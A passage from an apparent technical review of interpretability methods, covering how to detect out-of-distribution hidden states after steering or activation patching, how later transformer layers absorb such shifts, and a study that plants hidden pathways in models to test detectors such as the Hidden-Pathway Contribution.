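The usual remedy is to apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the reference states vary most, and to compute the distance only in those directions. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does this before using the distance to choose a steering strength. Their reason is that distances carry less information in many dimensions and that density estimates need too many samples. They set the cutoff at the 95th percentile of distances and liken it to a 5% significance level.

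With 20 retained directions, the typical distance is 4.5 and the 95th percentile is about 5.6. A shift of ten standard deviations within those directions raises the distance to about 11, and the test detects it nearly every time.

But PCA ranks directions by raw variance, so keeping only the top components discards the low-variance directions, where a shift of a given size is most abnormal. In the two-dimensional example, keeping one component leaves only x, so the 5-unit move along y, which scored 10 before, no longer affects the score.

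Vogels and colleagues partly guard against this by fitting the PCA to the pooled states of texts with and without the target behaviour. They argue that the two groups stay separable if the difference between them is larger than the variation within them. When it isn't, much of the steering vector v can fall outside the retained directions. Anyone using the method can check for this by projecting v onto those directions and measuring how much of its length remains.

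*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* keeps 200 directions and adds a term for the rest:

D² = Σ zᵢ²/λᵢ + ‖r‖²/λ₂₀₀

where zᵢ is the state's coordinate along retained direction i, λᵢ the variance there, and r everything PCA has discarded. This treats every discarded direction as if it varied as much as the 200th. Large moves outside the retained directions now register, though too weakly. With only x retained, the 5-unit move along y would count as 5/10 = 0.5 instead of 10.

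### reward-lens and its threshold of 2

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, which score texts instead of continuing them. One of its tools uses Mahalanobis distance to check activation patching, following the analysis by Grant and colleagues. The tool fits a mean and a covariance to each component's activations on unpatched texts. When a researcher patches a component, it computes the patched activation's Mahalanobis distance D and by default flags the activation if D > 2, "in σ units".

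Two standard deviations is a familiar cutoff for a single number. For a vector it depends on the dimension. These are the figures for natural states from a Gaussian whose covariance is exactly known:

| Dimensions | Natural states with D > 2 | Cutoff that flags 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 2.45 |
| 4 | 41% | 3.08 |
| 10 | 95% | 4.28 |
| 4,096 | practically all | 65.2 |

Activations in both reward models that Nadaf tested have 4,096 coordinates, so if the library applies the formula as written, it should flag nearly all of them, even unpatched ones. Perhaps "σ units" means that the user should divide D by its typical value of 64. Natural states would then score about 1, but the library would flag almost nothing, because a shift in one direction would have to reach 111 standard deviations before the score passed 2.

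Third, the code may add a constant to the variances to make the covariance matrix invertible, which would shrink all distances. The constant would have to increase the variances about a thousandfold to bring the distances of natural states down to 2, and a shift of ten standard deviations would then be a distance of 0.3.

The tool also classifies each flagged patch as harmless if it changes the score gap between the two texts by less than 10%, and pernicious otherwise. If every patch is flagged, the distance has no influence on this label, and "pernicious" only means that the patch changed the gap by at least 10%. The library also computes a reliability score, the share of components without a pernicious flag, and warns when it drops below 0.7. A run over all 64 attention and MLP steps would then trigger the warning once 20 of them had an effect that large, however natural the patched activations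 were. Nadaf reports no results for this check. A percentile from held-out activations would be a better default threshold for the distance.

### Nearest neighbours and local planes

Instead of summarising the reference sample by a mean and a covariance, a detector can compare h′ with individual natural states xᵢ. The simplest version is the distance to the nearest one:

d(h′) = minᵢ ‖h′ − xᵢ‖

It handles the ring correctly because the centre is 10 units from every natural state. The cutoff is again a percentile, this time of the distances from held-out natural states to the sample.

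Nearest-neighbour distance has the same problem in high dimensions. With 10,000 reference states in 4,096 independent directions of equal variance, a new natural state lies about 87 from its nearest neighbour, and a 10-unit shift raises this to about 88. The overall mean lies about 61 from the nearest reference state, so by this measure it looks more natural than any natural state. Real hidden states vary a lot in some directions and little in most, so their effective dimension is lower than 4,096 and the numbers are less extreme. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, Euclidean distance also gives no extra weight to the directions in which the states vary little.

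Grant and colleagues measured nearest-neighbour distance in both Euclidean and cosine form. They also paired each altered state with a different natural state. These methods can give different results. If an intervention moves every state close to the same natural one, each altered state has a near neighbour, but most are paired with a distant state.

Their local-PCA distance allows for states that lie near a surface. It takes the k nearest neighbours of a reference state and finds the directions that explain at least 95% of their variation. These directions form a flat approximation to the surface at that point. With Pᵢ the projection onto it,

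D_PCA(h′) = ‖(I − Pᵢ)(h′ − xᵢ)‖

which is large if h′ lies off to the side of the surface. Grant and colleagues describe xᵢ as the nearest reference state, but the formula they print takes the smallest residual over all reference states. These are different measures. Every point outside a circle lies on a line that touches the circle somewhere, so with a dense enough sample of the ring, the printed formula would give nearly zero for any point outside it.

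The number of neighbours also limits the method. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* uses 30, and 30 points span at most 29 directions around their mean. If natural states vary locally in 400 directions, the projection removes only about 4% of the length of a typical offset, so what remains is nearly the nearest-neighbour distance. The paper's results are consistent with this, as the two detectors almost always scored within 0.01 or 0.02 of each other across its language-model tests.

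Grant and colleagues' local linear reconstruction error measures how well a weighted sum of the neighbours can reproduce h′. The weights must add up to 1 but can be negative, so the sum can reach beyond the neighbours. For example, if the neighbours are at 0 and 1 on a line, weights of −9 and 10 reproduce the point 10 exactly. A small regularising term discourages such weights but does not rule them out. Both this measure and local PCA can therefore give a low score to a state that lies far beyond all the data along a flat stretch of the surface.

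### Sparse-autoencoder reconstruction error

A sparse autoencoder trained on natural states should reconstruct them better than it reconstructs unfamiliar ones. The score is the squared gap between the state and its reconstruction ĥ:

e(h′) = ‖h′ − ĥ(h′)‖²

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) argues that reconstruction error alone is not enough, because an autoencoder may reconstruct a strange state well by activating an unusual number of features. Its score combines the error, relative to the median error on the autoencoder's training data, with how strongly each feature is active and how often it was active in training. The paper developed the score for unusual inputs and reports consistent classifications across layers.

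Steered states are harder to detect. Suppose someone adds αdᵢ to a hidden state, where dᵢ is one of the autoencoder's feature directions. An ideal autoencoder would raise the activation of feature i by α without changing the reconstruction error, however large α is. The number of active features would rise by at most one. Detecting the steering requires comparing feature i's activation with its natural range, which amounts to a projection check with a direction from the autoencoder.

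A low reconstruction error doesn't prove that a state is natural. Grant and colleagues found that an autoencoder's reconstructions differ from natural states even when no feature is clamped. But feeding a reconstruction back into the same autoencoder probably produces only a small error, because the autoencoder can already express that state as a sum of its features.

### Distances between whole samples

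Earth mover's distance, which Grant and colleagues used for their main comparison, scores a whole set of altered states, so it has no cutoff for a single state. It can support a claim about a method, such as "this kind of patching shifts states", but it doesn't show which states moved. Because the distance is an average over the set, it rises by at most 0.5 if 1 state in 100 moves by 50 units.

Grant and colleagues subtract the distance between two natural samples as a baseline, but with plain distances this can greatly underestimate a shift. If every state in the 4,096-dimensional Gaussian is shifted by 10 in the same direction, the true distance between the two distributions is exactly 10. But two samples of a thousand states have matched pairs nearly 90 apart even without a shift, and the shift adds only about 0.6, which is all that remains after subtracting the baseline. With squared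 distances, the shift adds 100 to the average cost whatever the baseline, so the subtraction recovers the square of the true distance. Grant and colleagues print the formula with plain distances, but they used an approximate solver with the setting p = 2, which normally means squared distances. Their positive results hold either way, but how to interpret the size of the excess over the baseline depends on which distance they used.

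Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, use Fréchet distance, which summarises each sample by its mean and covariance:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

They compared natural states with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions and with states that a diffusion model generated from random noise. Each sample had 50,000 states.

| Comparison | Llama 1B, 2,048 coordinates | Llama 8B, 4,096 coordinates |
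|---|---|---|
| Natural states with other natural states | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Natural states with autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |
| Natural states with generated states (best model) | 0.53 | 5.93 |

The Fréchet distance between two samples of natural states from the 8B model is larger than the distance between natural states and reconstructions from the 1B model. A Fréchet distance is therefore hard to interpret without the natural baseline for the same model, layer and sample size. It also depends only on the mean and covariance, so it is zero between a ring and a round Gaussian cloud that share both.

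### Scores from generative models

The most flexible option is to train a model of the distribution of hidden states itself. Luo and colleagues trained diffusion models on one billion residual-stream states. During training they mix a natural state z₀ with random noise ε,

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

and the network learns to predict ε − z₀ from the mixture. They use the trained network to correct steered states. As a detector, one could mix an altered state with noise in the same way and measure how wrong the prediction is, on the theory that the network does worse on states unlike its training data.

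Related work uses diffusion models to estimate the probability density of representations. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives a lower bound on a representation's likelihood from the squared error between predicted and actual noise, and computes the exact likelihood by solving a differential equation. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) trains a diffusion model on an image network's representations and uses the likelihood as an out-of-distribution score. Neither paper studies steered language models.

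Density can be a misleading score because generative models often assign higher density to out-of-distribution samples than to in-distribution ones, which *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls the "likelihood paradox." *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, notes that this can happen when an unnatural sample lies closer to the peak of the density than natural ones do.

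In the Gaussian example, the log-density is a constant minus D²/2, where D is the Mahalanobis distance, so an exact density does no better here than Mahalanobis distance. The 10-unit shift lowers the log-density by about 50, and its standard deviation across natural states is 45. The mean has a log-density about 2,048 higher than a typical natural state.

As a less extreme case, suppose an intervention smooths away detail by halving the standard deviation in 1,000 of the 4,096 directions. The typical D falls from 64 to about 58, and the log-density rises by 375. A test that flags only low density would rate these states as unusually natural, but a two-sided test would flag them because D has changed by more than eight times its usual standard deviation.

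Kernel density estimation, another of Grant and colleagues' measures, places a small Gaussian of width b on every reference state and averages them:

p̂(h′) ∝ (1/n) Σ exp( −‖h′ − xᵢ‖² / 2b² )

In many dimensions this is close to nearest-neighbour distance, because closer reference states contribute far more than those only slightly farther away. In the earlier example, with b near 1, a reference state at a distance of 87 contributes more than e²⁰⁰ times as much as one at 90.5.

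### Problems with the reference sample

A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. If it is estimated from 4,096 or fewer reference states, it has no inverse. Some programs then use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions that the sample doesn't cover. The resulting Mahalanobis distances are meaningless on the sample itself, because 1,000 states in general position all have a distance of exactly 999/√1,000 ≈ 31.6, whatever the data look like.

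More data helps slowly. Even when the covariance is estimated from 50,000 independent Gaussian states, those states have a typical distance of 64.0, while new natural states have one of 66.8, because the estimate fits random variation in its own sample. The gap of 2.8 is more than three times the effect of the 10-unit shift. If a researcher sets the cutoff on the states used to estimate the covariance, nearly every new natural state will exceed it, so the cutoff needs to be set on held-out states. Tokens from the same text also have related hidden states, so 50,000 tokens from 100 documents contain less information than 50,000 independent ones. Luo and colleagues took one token per document when they computed Fréchet distances.

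Nearest-neighbour scores have a similar problem. A reference state has distance zero from itself, so counting it among its own neighbours makes natural distances look far too small.

A coordinate with values near 1,000 would dominate the others, so Luo and colleagues subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation before training. This rescaling doesn't remove correlations, so Euclidean length can still understate how unusual a shift is. In the earlier pair of coordinates with correlation 0.99, raising one rescaled coordinate by 0.7 and lowering the other by 0.7 gives a shift of Euclidean length about 1, which is about ten standard deviations in that direction. A smaller problem is that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounds values between 512 and 1,024 to multiples of 4, so much of the recorded variation in a large coordinate may be rounding error.

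The first token can badly distort a covariance estimate. Luo and colleagues leave out the beginning-of-sequence marker, which many models place before the text. Suppose natural states have a standard deviation of 5 along some direction, and each 100-token text opens with one marker whose state lies 500 away from the others along that direction. Pooling all the tokens raises the standard deviation to 50, so a shift of 50 units counts as one standard deviation instead of ten. Including the marker would also make an altered state in the middle of a sentence look fairly ordinary if it lay near the marker's usual position.

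Differences between layers and positions are easier to handle in principle, because each can have its own reference sample, but this multiplies the data and work required. Luo and colleagues trained their main models on the middle layer alone. Vogels and colleagues fit a distribution at each layer using only the last token of each prompt, then apply it at every steered position. The hidden state of a token in the middle of a long answer may differ from that of a prompt's last token for reasons unrelated to steering, in which case the distance reflects position as well as steering.

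## What later layers do with an out-of-distribution hidden state

Suppose someone adds a steering vector at layer 20 of a 32-layer model. The altered state passes through twelve more layers, a final normalisation and the unembedding matrix before it affects the text. The effect of normalisation follows from its formula, while the effect on attention has to be deduced at least partly from the equations. Researchers have measured the responses of MLP units and the final output more directly.

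### Normalisation and the shrinking share

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final logits are a sum with one common divisor. McGrath and colleagues write them as

logits = (1/σ(hᴸ)) · Σₗ (aˡ + mˡ) · G·W_U

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. Steering puts one more term, αv, into the sum. If that makes the final state longer, σ rises, and every other term shrinks with it. In the earlier example, a vector of length 300 at right angles to a state of length 100 gave a state of length 316. Suppose the other terms together put the right next word 4 logits ahead of a wrong one, which means odds of about 55 to 1. After the division, the same terms give a lead of only 1.27 logits, or 3.5 to 1. The vector's own preference between the two words comes on top of that.

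This calculation assumes that αv reaches the last layer unchanged and that the other layers add the same outputs they would have added without it, and neither assumption is quite true. Hidden states also tend to grow in norm through the layers, so a vector added early makes up a smaller share of the final state than of the state it was added to.

The layers in between also lose influence. They work from a normalised copy of the state, so their outputs probably stay near their usual size however long the state has become. An output of length 30, at right angles to the state, turns a state of length 100 by 17 degrees but a state of length 316 by only 5. Turning the longer state back towards its usual direction would then take several times as many layer outputs.

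Ablation can have the opposite effect. Removing a component often shortens the final state, and the normalisation then enlarges what is left. Suppose the top token has a logit of 20, of which one attention head supplies 1.5, and removing the head shortens the final state by 5%. The normalisation raises the remaining 18.5 to 19.5, so the logit falls by 0.5 instead of 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this effect offset around 30% of a head's direct contribution, averaged over many layers. The figure is rough because the paper limits each token's ratio to between 0 and 100%, which counts a token as zero when the rescaling made its loss worse.

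The rescaling also makes the recovery look better than it is, because it enlarges the logits of competing tokens too. If the runner-up's logit was 16, it is now 16.8, and the top token's lead has fallen from 4 to 2.6. Without any rescaling, the lead would have been 2.5.

### Attention scores and MLP units

In attention, the score between a token i and an earlier token j depends on both of their normalised states. Let M be the matrix that combines the query and key weights, and s the amount by which normalisation divides each state. If every token has received the same vector, the score is

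(1/s²) · [ hᵢᵀMhⱼ + α·vᵀMhⱼ + α·hᵢᵀMv + α²·vᵀMv ]

The last two terms are the same for every j, so they cancel in the softmax, which depends only on differences between scores. The first term is the ordinary match between tokens i and j. The second compares token j with the steering vector instead of with token i, and it grows relative to the first as α increases.

Both are also divided by s², which is ten times its normal value with the lengths used above. If one token leads another by 4 in the ordinary match, this division reduces its attention weight from 55 times the other's to about 1.5 times. At high strength, attention should therefore spread more evenly over the text, and any remaining preference should depend more on v than on the current word. The values that attention mixes also all contain the same share of v, so the output contains v whichever tokens get the most weight.

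This is a deduction from a simplified layer. Many models encode positions by rotating queries and keys, so the terms that cancel here vary with distance and don't cancel exactly. If the program steers only the generated tokens and not the prompt, the fourth term appears in only some scores and can pull attention towards or away from the steered tokens.

An MLP unit computes a weighted sum of the normalised state, adds a bias and applies a threshold-like function. A unit that switches on when the text contributes more than 2 standard deviations is normally on at about 2% of tokens. If normalisation multiplies the text's contribution by 0.316, that contribution must be 6.3 standard deviations before scaling to reach the same threshold, so the unit practically never switches on unless the steering vector also raises its input. If the vector alone contributes 3, which is above the threshold of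 2, the unit is on at nearly every token. As α becomes very large, each unit's input approaches a constant value across tokens, and the MLP's output no longer depends on the text.

Switching many units on or off isn't in itself a sign of damage. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gradually moved a hidden state in Qwen2-0.5B from its value on one prompt to its value on another. Hundreds or thousands of the last layer's 4,864 gates changed sign between the two ends, even though both ends were natural states with sensible predictions.

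### Why small shifts often do little

The main purpose of that experiment was to see how the output changes along the way. Janiak and colleagues took two prompts with hidden states A and B after the first layer, at the last token. They ran the first prompt with its state replaced by a mixture of the two, and measured how far the final hidden state F moved:

d(t) = ‖F(A) − F(A + t(B − A))‖, for t from 0 to 1

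For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", d hardly changed at first, rose steeply somewhere in the middle and then levelled off. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions, and others call them activation plateaus. For endings with nearly the same meaning, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight, which Janiak and colleagues take to mean that both states lie in one region.

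They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Randomly initialised models gave nearly straight lines. The jump became sharper with training and model size. So models learn this flatness, and it is the most direct explanation for why weak steering often leaves a text unchanged. The later layers turn a slightly altered state into nearly the same output.

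This result may not fully carry over to steering, for two reasons. Crossing the jump leads to another natural state and another sensible prediction, so the curves don't show what happens to a state pushed away from all natural ones. The shift was also made after the first layer, whereas people usually steer at middle layers, where fewer layers remain to absorb the change. When Janiak and colleagues made the shift after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B, the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump.

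*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) suggests that plateaus surround real hidden states in particular. Artificial states built from sparse-autoencoder features behaved like real ones in one sensitivity test but had no plateaus around them. If that holds more widely, a model can absorb a small shift away from a natural state better than the same shift from a state that is already unnatural.

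*Activation Plateaus* (2025), a post by Shinkle and Heimersheim, investigates which parts of the network produce the flat stretches. Softmax is one candidate, because when one attention score is much higher than the rest, a moderate change in it hardly alters the weights. Shinkle shows that interpolating between two constructed states can produce a plateau in an attention head's output, but adds that attention turned out not to cause the plateaus in real models.

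#### Random directions and meaningful ones

How large a shift the model tolerates depends on the shift's direction. Lee (2024) found that the first baselines for GPT-2 were flawed because their "random" direction was another state minus the original one, so moving along it also removed part of the original state. With a baseline that avoids this, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that sparse-autoencoder directions affected the output more than the baseline for some autoencoders and less for others. Directions from autoencoders with fewer active features per token had the larger effect.

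Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, ran a more careful version on six models from different families. They rotated the hidden state at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the state at the second-to-last layer moved. They took the edge of the plateau to be the angle at which this movement passed a threshold. In Gemma-2-9B, rotating towards a difference-of-means direction for wealth or gender moved the later state more than rotating towards a typical random direction, at every angle and for at least 63% of the texts. A typical steering vector therefore seems to take a state off its plateau sooner than a random change of the same size.

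Their main result concerns mixtures. If r₁ and r₂ are the sizes of push needed along two directions alone, they fit the size r needed for a mixture at angle φ with

(r·cos φ / r₁)ᵖ + (r·sin φ / r₂)ᵖ = 1

At p = 2, a mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs the same push as either one alone. Above 2, the mixture needs a larger push, so the network is more sensitive to the pure directions. The median p was 2.30 for differences of means and close to 2 for random and principal-component directions. The difference is consistent but small, because at p = 2.3 an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than either direction alone.

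Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim read this as a sign of error correction, in which a network that packs many features into few dimensions suppresses the interference between them. They also allow for other explanations, including that later layers map small departures from the activation manifold back onto it. They used five-token texts and measured hidden states, with a check on the output probabilities, but they also give a few completions. In one, they turned Gemma's hidden state 30 degrees towards poverty, about as far as adding a vector of length 58 would turn a state of length 100. Gemma continued "The other day I met someone who" with a readable story about a man who had no money for food.

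They found clear plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, whereas Janiak and colleagues had reported Gemma as the exception among the models they tried. The two groups moved the hidden state in different ways, which may explain the disagreement.

Steering in a random direction affects the text once the steering is strong enough. *Many Are My Names* (2026) steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaling each to a peak activation drawn from real autoencoder features. At the three layers, 36, 30 and 20 of them passed the paper's screening test. Some changed the tone, nearly always to something like "atmospheric" or "melancholic", but none made the model behave like an assistant, though some real features did. The region around a natural state where changes have little effect is thus fairly small compared with the strengths people use for steering.

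### Self-repair after an ablation

A model can lose a whole component and still give nearly the same answer, because later layers change what they contribute. McGrath and colleagues tested this on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. They removed each layer's attention output in turn by resampling. They then compared the output's direct effect on the top token's logit with the total effect of removing it and letting later layers adjust.

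For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer's output was smaller than its direct effect, even though the missing output might also disrupt later layers that rely on it. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

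The second reaction needs no mechanism that detects damage. Suppose an attention layer adds 5 to a logit and a later MLP always subtracts 40% of what attention added, for a net contribution of 3. Ablating the attention layer removes both terms, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 5, and the model appears to have repaired 40% of the loss. An MLP like this would also cancel 40% of what steering adds in the same direction, though McGrath and colleagues tested only ablation.

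Their model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the reason it tolerates missing layers. They conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components and so favors models that can work without them.

The result probably doesn't carry over to strong steering. If the steering vector is three times as long as the hidden state, only a small part of the later layers' input comes from the original text, and they could restore only what that part still contains. *Explorations of Self-Repair* also describes the effect as noisy from token to token. Both papers measured the logits of single tokens, so neither shows that a longer passage would stay fluent.

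### When no layers are left

Turner and colleagues found that changing the very last residual stream broke the syntax of the generated text. The likely reason is that nothing remains after it except normalisation and unembedding. A vector added there contributes a fixed list of numbers to the logits, the same at every step:

change in logits = αv·G·W_U / σ

apart from the scale factor σ. Suppose the vector is about weddings. After "I'm going", the word "to" might lead "wedding" by 9 logits. After "talk about the", "wedding" might trail the best word by 2. Adding 5 to "wedding" produces a sentence about a wedding and leaves the grammar alone. Adding 10 produces "I'm going wedding".

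At a middle layer, the same vector can act as information about the topic. Later layers combine it with what they have computed about grammar, so "wedding" becomes more likely mainly where a noun fits. Attention can also pass the information to later tokens. No attention step follows the last layer, so a change made there affects later words only through the token that the program picks. Plateaus and self-repair can't dampen such a change, since both depend on later layers.

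### A silent unit in a small circuit

So far the altered state has gone through the model's usual machinery with unusual inputs. It can also switch on a unit that natural states never activate. Grant and colleagues built a circuit small enough to check by hand. It takes a state with four coordinates and has three ReLU units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

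The score is u₁ + u₂ + u₃, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The mean-difference patch adds the difference between the class means, [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5], to the two B states.

| State | Vector | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
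| B, case 2 | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch turns both B states into A. In case 1 it does so entirely through a hidden pathway, the third unit, which is zero for all four natural states. In case 2 the patched state is also absent from the natural data, but the third unit stays inactive and the answer comes from the first unit, which also responds to one of the natural A states. Grant and colleagues' statement that the patch crosses the decision boundary only by activating the off-manifold circuit is therefore true only of case 1.

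They add that projecting the patched states onto the convex hull of class A removes the effect. This is true in both cases, but it can't show that the silent unit was responsible, because case 2 never used that unit. The hull is the line segment between the two A states, and both patched states project onto its midpoint, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0], which is the mean of class A. The circuit gives this point a score of 0. So the "natural" replacement doesn't count as class A because it is an average, which is also the problem with mean ablation.

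Grant and colleagues extend the example to show how a hidden pathway can matter later. They add a third possible answer, C, whose score depends partly on u₃ and partly on a number supplied by the context. For natural states, the context number must exceed 1.25 before C wins. In the patched case 1, the leftover 0.5 in the third unit lowers that threshold to 0.75. The patch therefore looks fine at a context value of 0.5, but at 1 it makes C win, which would not happen with a natural state.

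### How often do such pathways matter?

Hand-built circuits prove only that hidden pathways are possible. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) described how patching a subspace could produce one in a real model. This requires one direction along which natural states vary with the answer without affecting later layers, and a second along which natural states don't vary but would affect later layers if they did.

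The two coordinates are n and d. In natural text, n is 2 on prompts about Rome and −2 on prompts about Paris, and d is always 0. A search for a good patching direction might choose v = [1, 1]/√2, halfway between the n and d axes. Copying the Rome state's component along v into the Paris state changes [−2, 0] to [0, 2]. This gives d a value it never has in natural text, and the answer changes to Rome. The model normally ignores n and doesn't use d, but a researcher would wrongly conclude from this result that it stores the city along v.

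*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* recounts that Wu and colleagues (2024) disputed how common this is in practice. Almost any useful direction can be split into a part that later layers ignore and a part that they respond to, so the split alone proves nothing. The important question is whether the part they respond to varies in natural text, but even a genuine signal may well be spread over many directions, with only a little variation in each. Nobody could settle the dispute by looking at successful patches, because an ordinary model has no record of which ones succeeded for the right reason.

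### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a preprint from September 2026 by Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen, creates such a record. They added hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit reads the normalised input x of an MLP along some direction u:

a(x) = ReLU(u·x − b)

They set b slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, so the unit is inactive on all of those prompts and doesn't change the model's answers to them. If an intervention pushes u·x above b, the unit activates and shifts the answer. Switching off the planted units then shows whether an intervention's success depended on them.

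The main tasks are choices between two words. One tests verb agreement, with "are" or "is" after "The keys near the cabinet". The other tests pronouns, with "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions over 928 configurations, including full patches, mean differences at up to five times their normal length, and directions found by distributed alignment search.

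The pathways were of four kinds. The first consisted of new units, the second drove one existing neuron outside its usual range, and the third did the same with 64 neurons. The fourth, called in-range, spread the effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its usual range, so only the combination was unnatural.

#### The Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen propose a test that looks at the later layers instead of the altered state. Let LD be the difference between the logits of the two answers after the intervention. They run the model again from the same altered state, but clamp every later MLP neuron at the final position to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile. This gives a new difference, LD_Π. The Hidden-Pathway Contribution is

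HPC = max(0, sign(LD)·(LD − LD_Π)) / median |LD(x)|

with the median taken over natural prompts. If an intervention gives "are" a lead of 4, clamping reduces this to 1, and a typical natural lead is 3, then HPC = 1. Activity outside the natural ranges has supplied as much as a whole ordinary decision. A shift that later layers ignore gives 0, however far it moves the state.

The detectors were compared on how well they identified which interventions had relied on a planted pathway, using only interventions that produced the desired answer. The AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success that used the wrong mechanism than to a randomly chosen genuine success, so 0.5 is chance.

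| Detector | First three kinds of pathway | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| HPC with each neuron clamped | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| HPC after projection onto nearby natural activity | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the pronoun task, nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances scored below chance for every model, so successes that used a planted pathway tended to look more natural than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one. When the comparison also included failed interventions, the same distances scored higher, from 0.53 to 0.84 across models and tasks. They are better at finding states that trigger a pathway than at identifying which successes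 to distrust.

HPC's high scores should be discounted somewhat. For pathways made of new units, the clamp switches those units off, which is nearly the operation that defines the right answer. Liu and Chen call these cases a sanity check. When they pooled all GPT-2 pronoun results instead of averaging over configurations, the scores for the first three kinds fell to between 0.68 and 0.77. Rerunning one configuration on another GPU reduced the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and HPC's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76.

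In-range states, in which each neuron's activity is normal but the combination is not, are harder to detect, and the problem remains unsolved. Clamping single neurons can't remove such a combination. First projecting the later activity onto nearby natural activity raises the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen. The score reaches only 0.48 on Qwen's pronoun task, where no other detector does reliably better than chance.

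Searching for a direction makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with the first three kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of the search's successes on pronouns came mainly through the planted units. The planted route was evidently easier to find than the model's own. For verb agreement, the share was at most about 7% in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, but reached 76% in Qwen.

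#### Unmodified models

HPC can still be measured without planted pathways, although there is no right answer to compare it with. In every model and task, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions had an HPC above 1. For mean-difference patches, the standard intervention closest to steering, the share was at most 0.2%. HPC had almost no relation to how far the altered state was from natural ones, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.21.

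Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. Liu and Chen ran a search on it that excluded the direction they had already found and the strongest natural components. With one or four components excluded, about 30% of the search's successes on verb agreement had HPC above 1 (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as did 12% to 14% of those on pronouns. The neurons involved were ordinary ones pushed beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen treat these as candidates, because clamping can overstate how much a decision depends on a neuron when later layers compensate.

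The low rates elsewhere give Wu and colleagues some support, but only for pathways that HPC can detect. In models with planted pathways, the same cutoff flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes of the first three kinds and at most 2.6% of in-range successes. HPC covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention. In the two largest models, it covers only every second layer.

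None of this measures fluency, because logit difference (LD) compares only two words. An intervention can put "are" 3 logits ahead of "is", with every neuron in its natural range, while an unrelated token is 5 logits above "are". The benchmark would count that as a success, even though a program that samples from the model would be much more likely to print the unrelated token than either word.

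## How damage builds up over generated tokens

Much of the evidence for steering comes from short tests. A test that compares "are" with "is" ends after one token, and Braun notes that steering vectors have proved effective in constrained settings, such as multiple-choice benchmarks. Over a paragraph, steering has many more chances to do harm. If it gives each token an independent 1% chance of being clearly wrong, 87% of 200-token paragraphs will contain at least one error. A reader would forgive one odd word, but a whole paragraph usually collapses only when one error makes the next more likely.

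### Three routes from one token to the next

An intervention can affect later tokens because the program applies it again, because the model stores the altered states, and because the model's output becomes part of its input.

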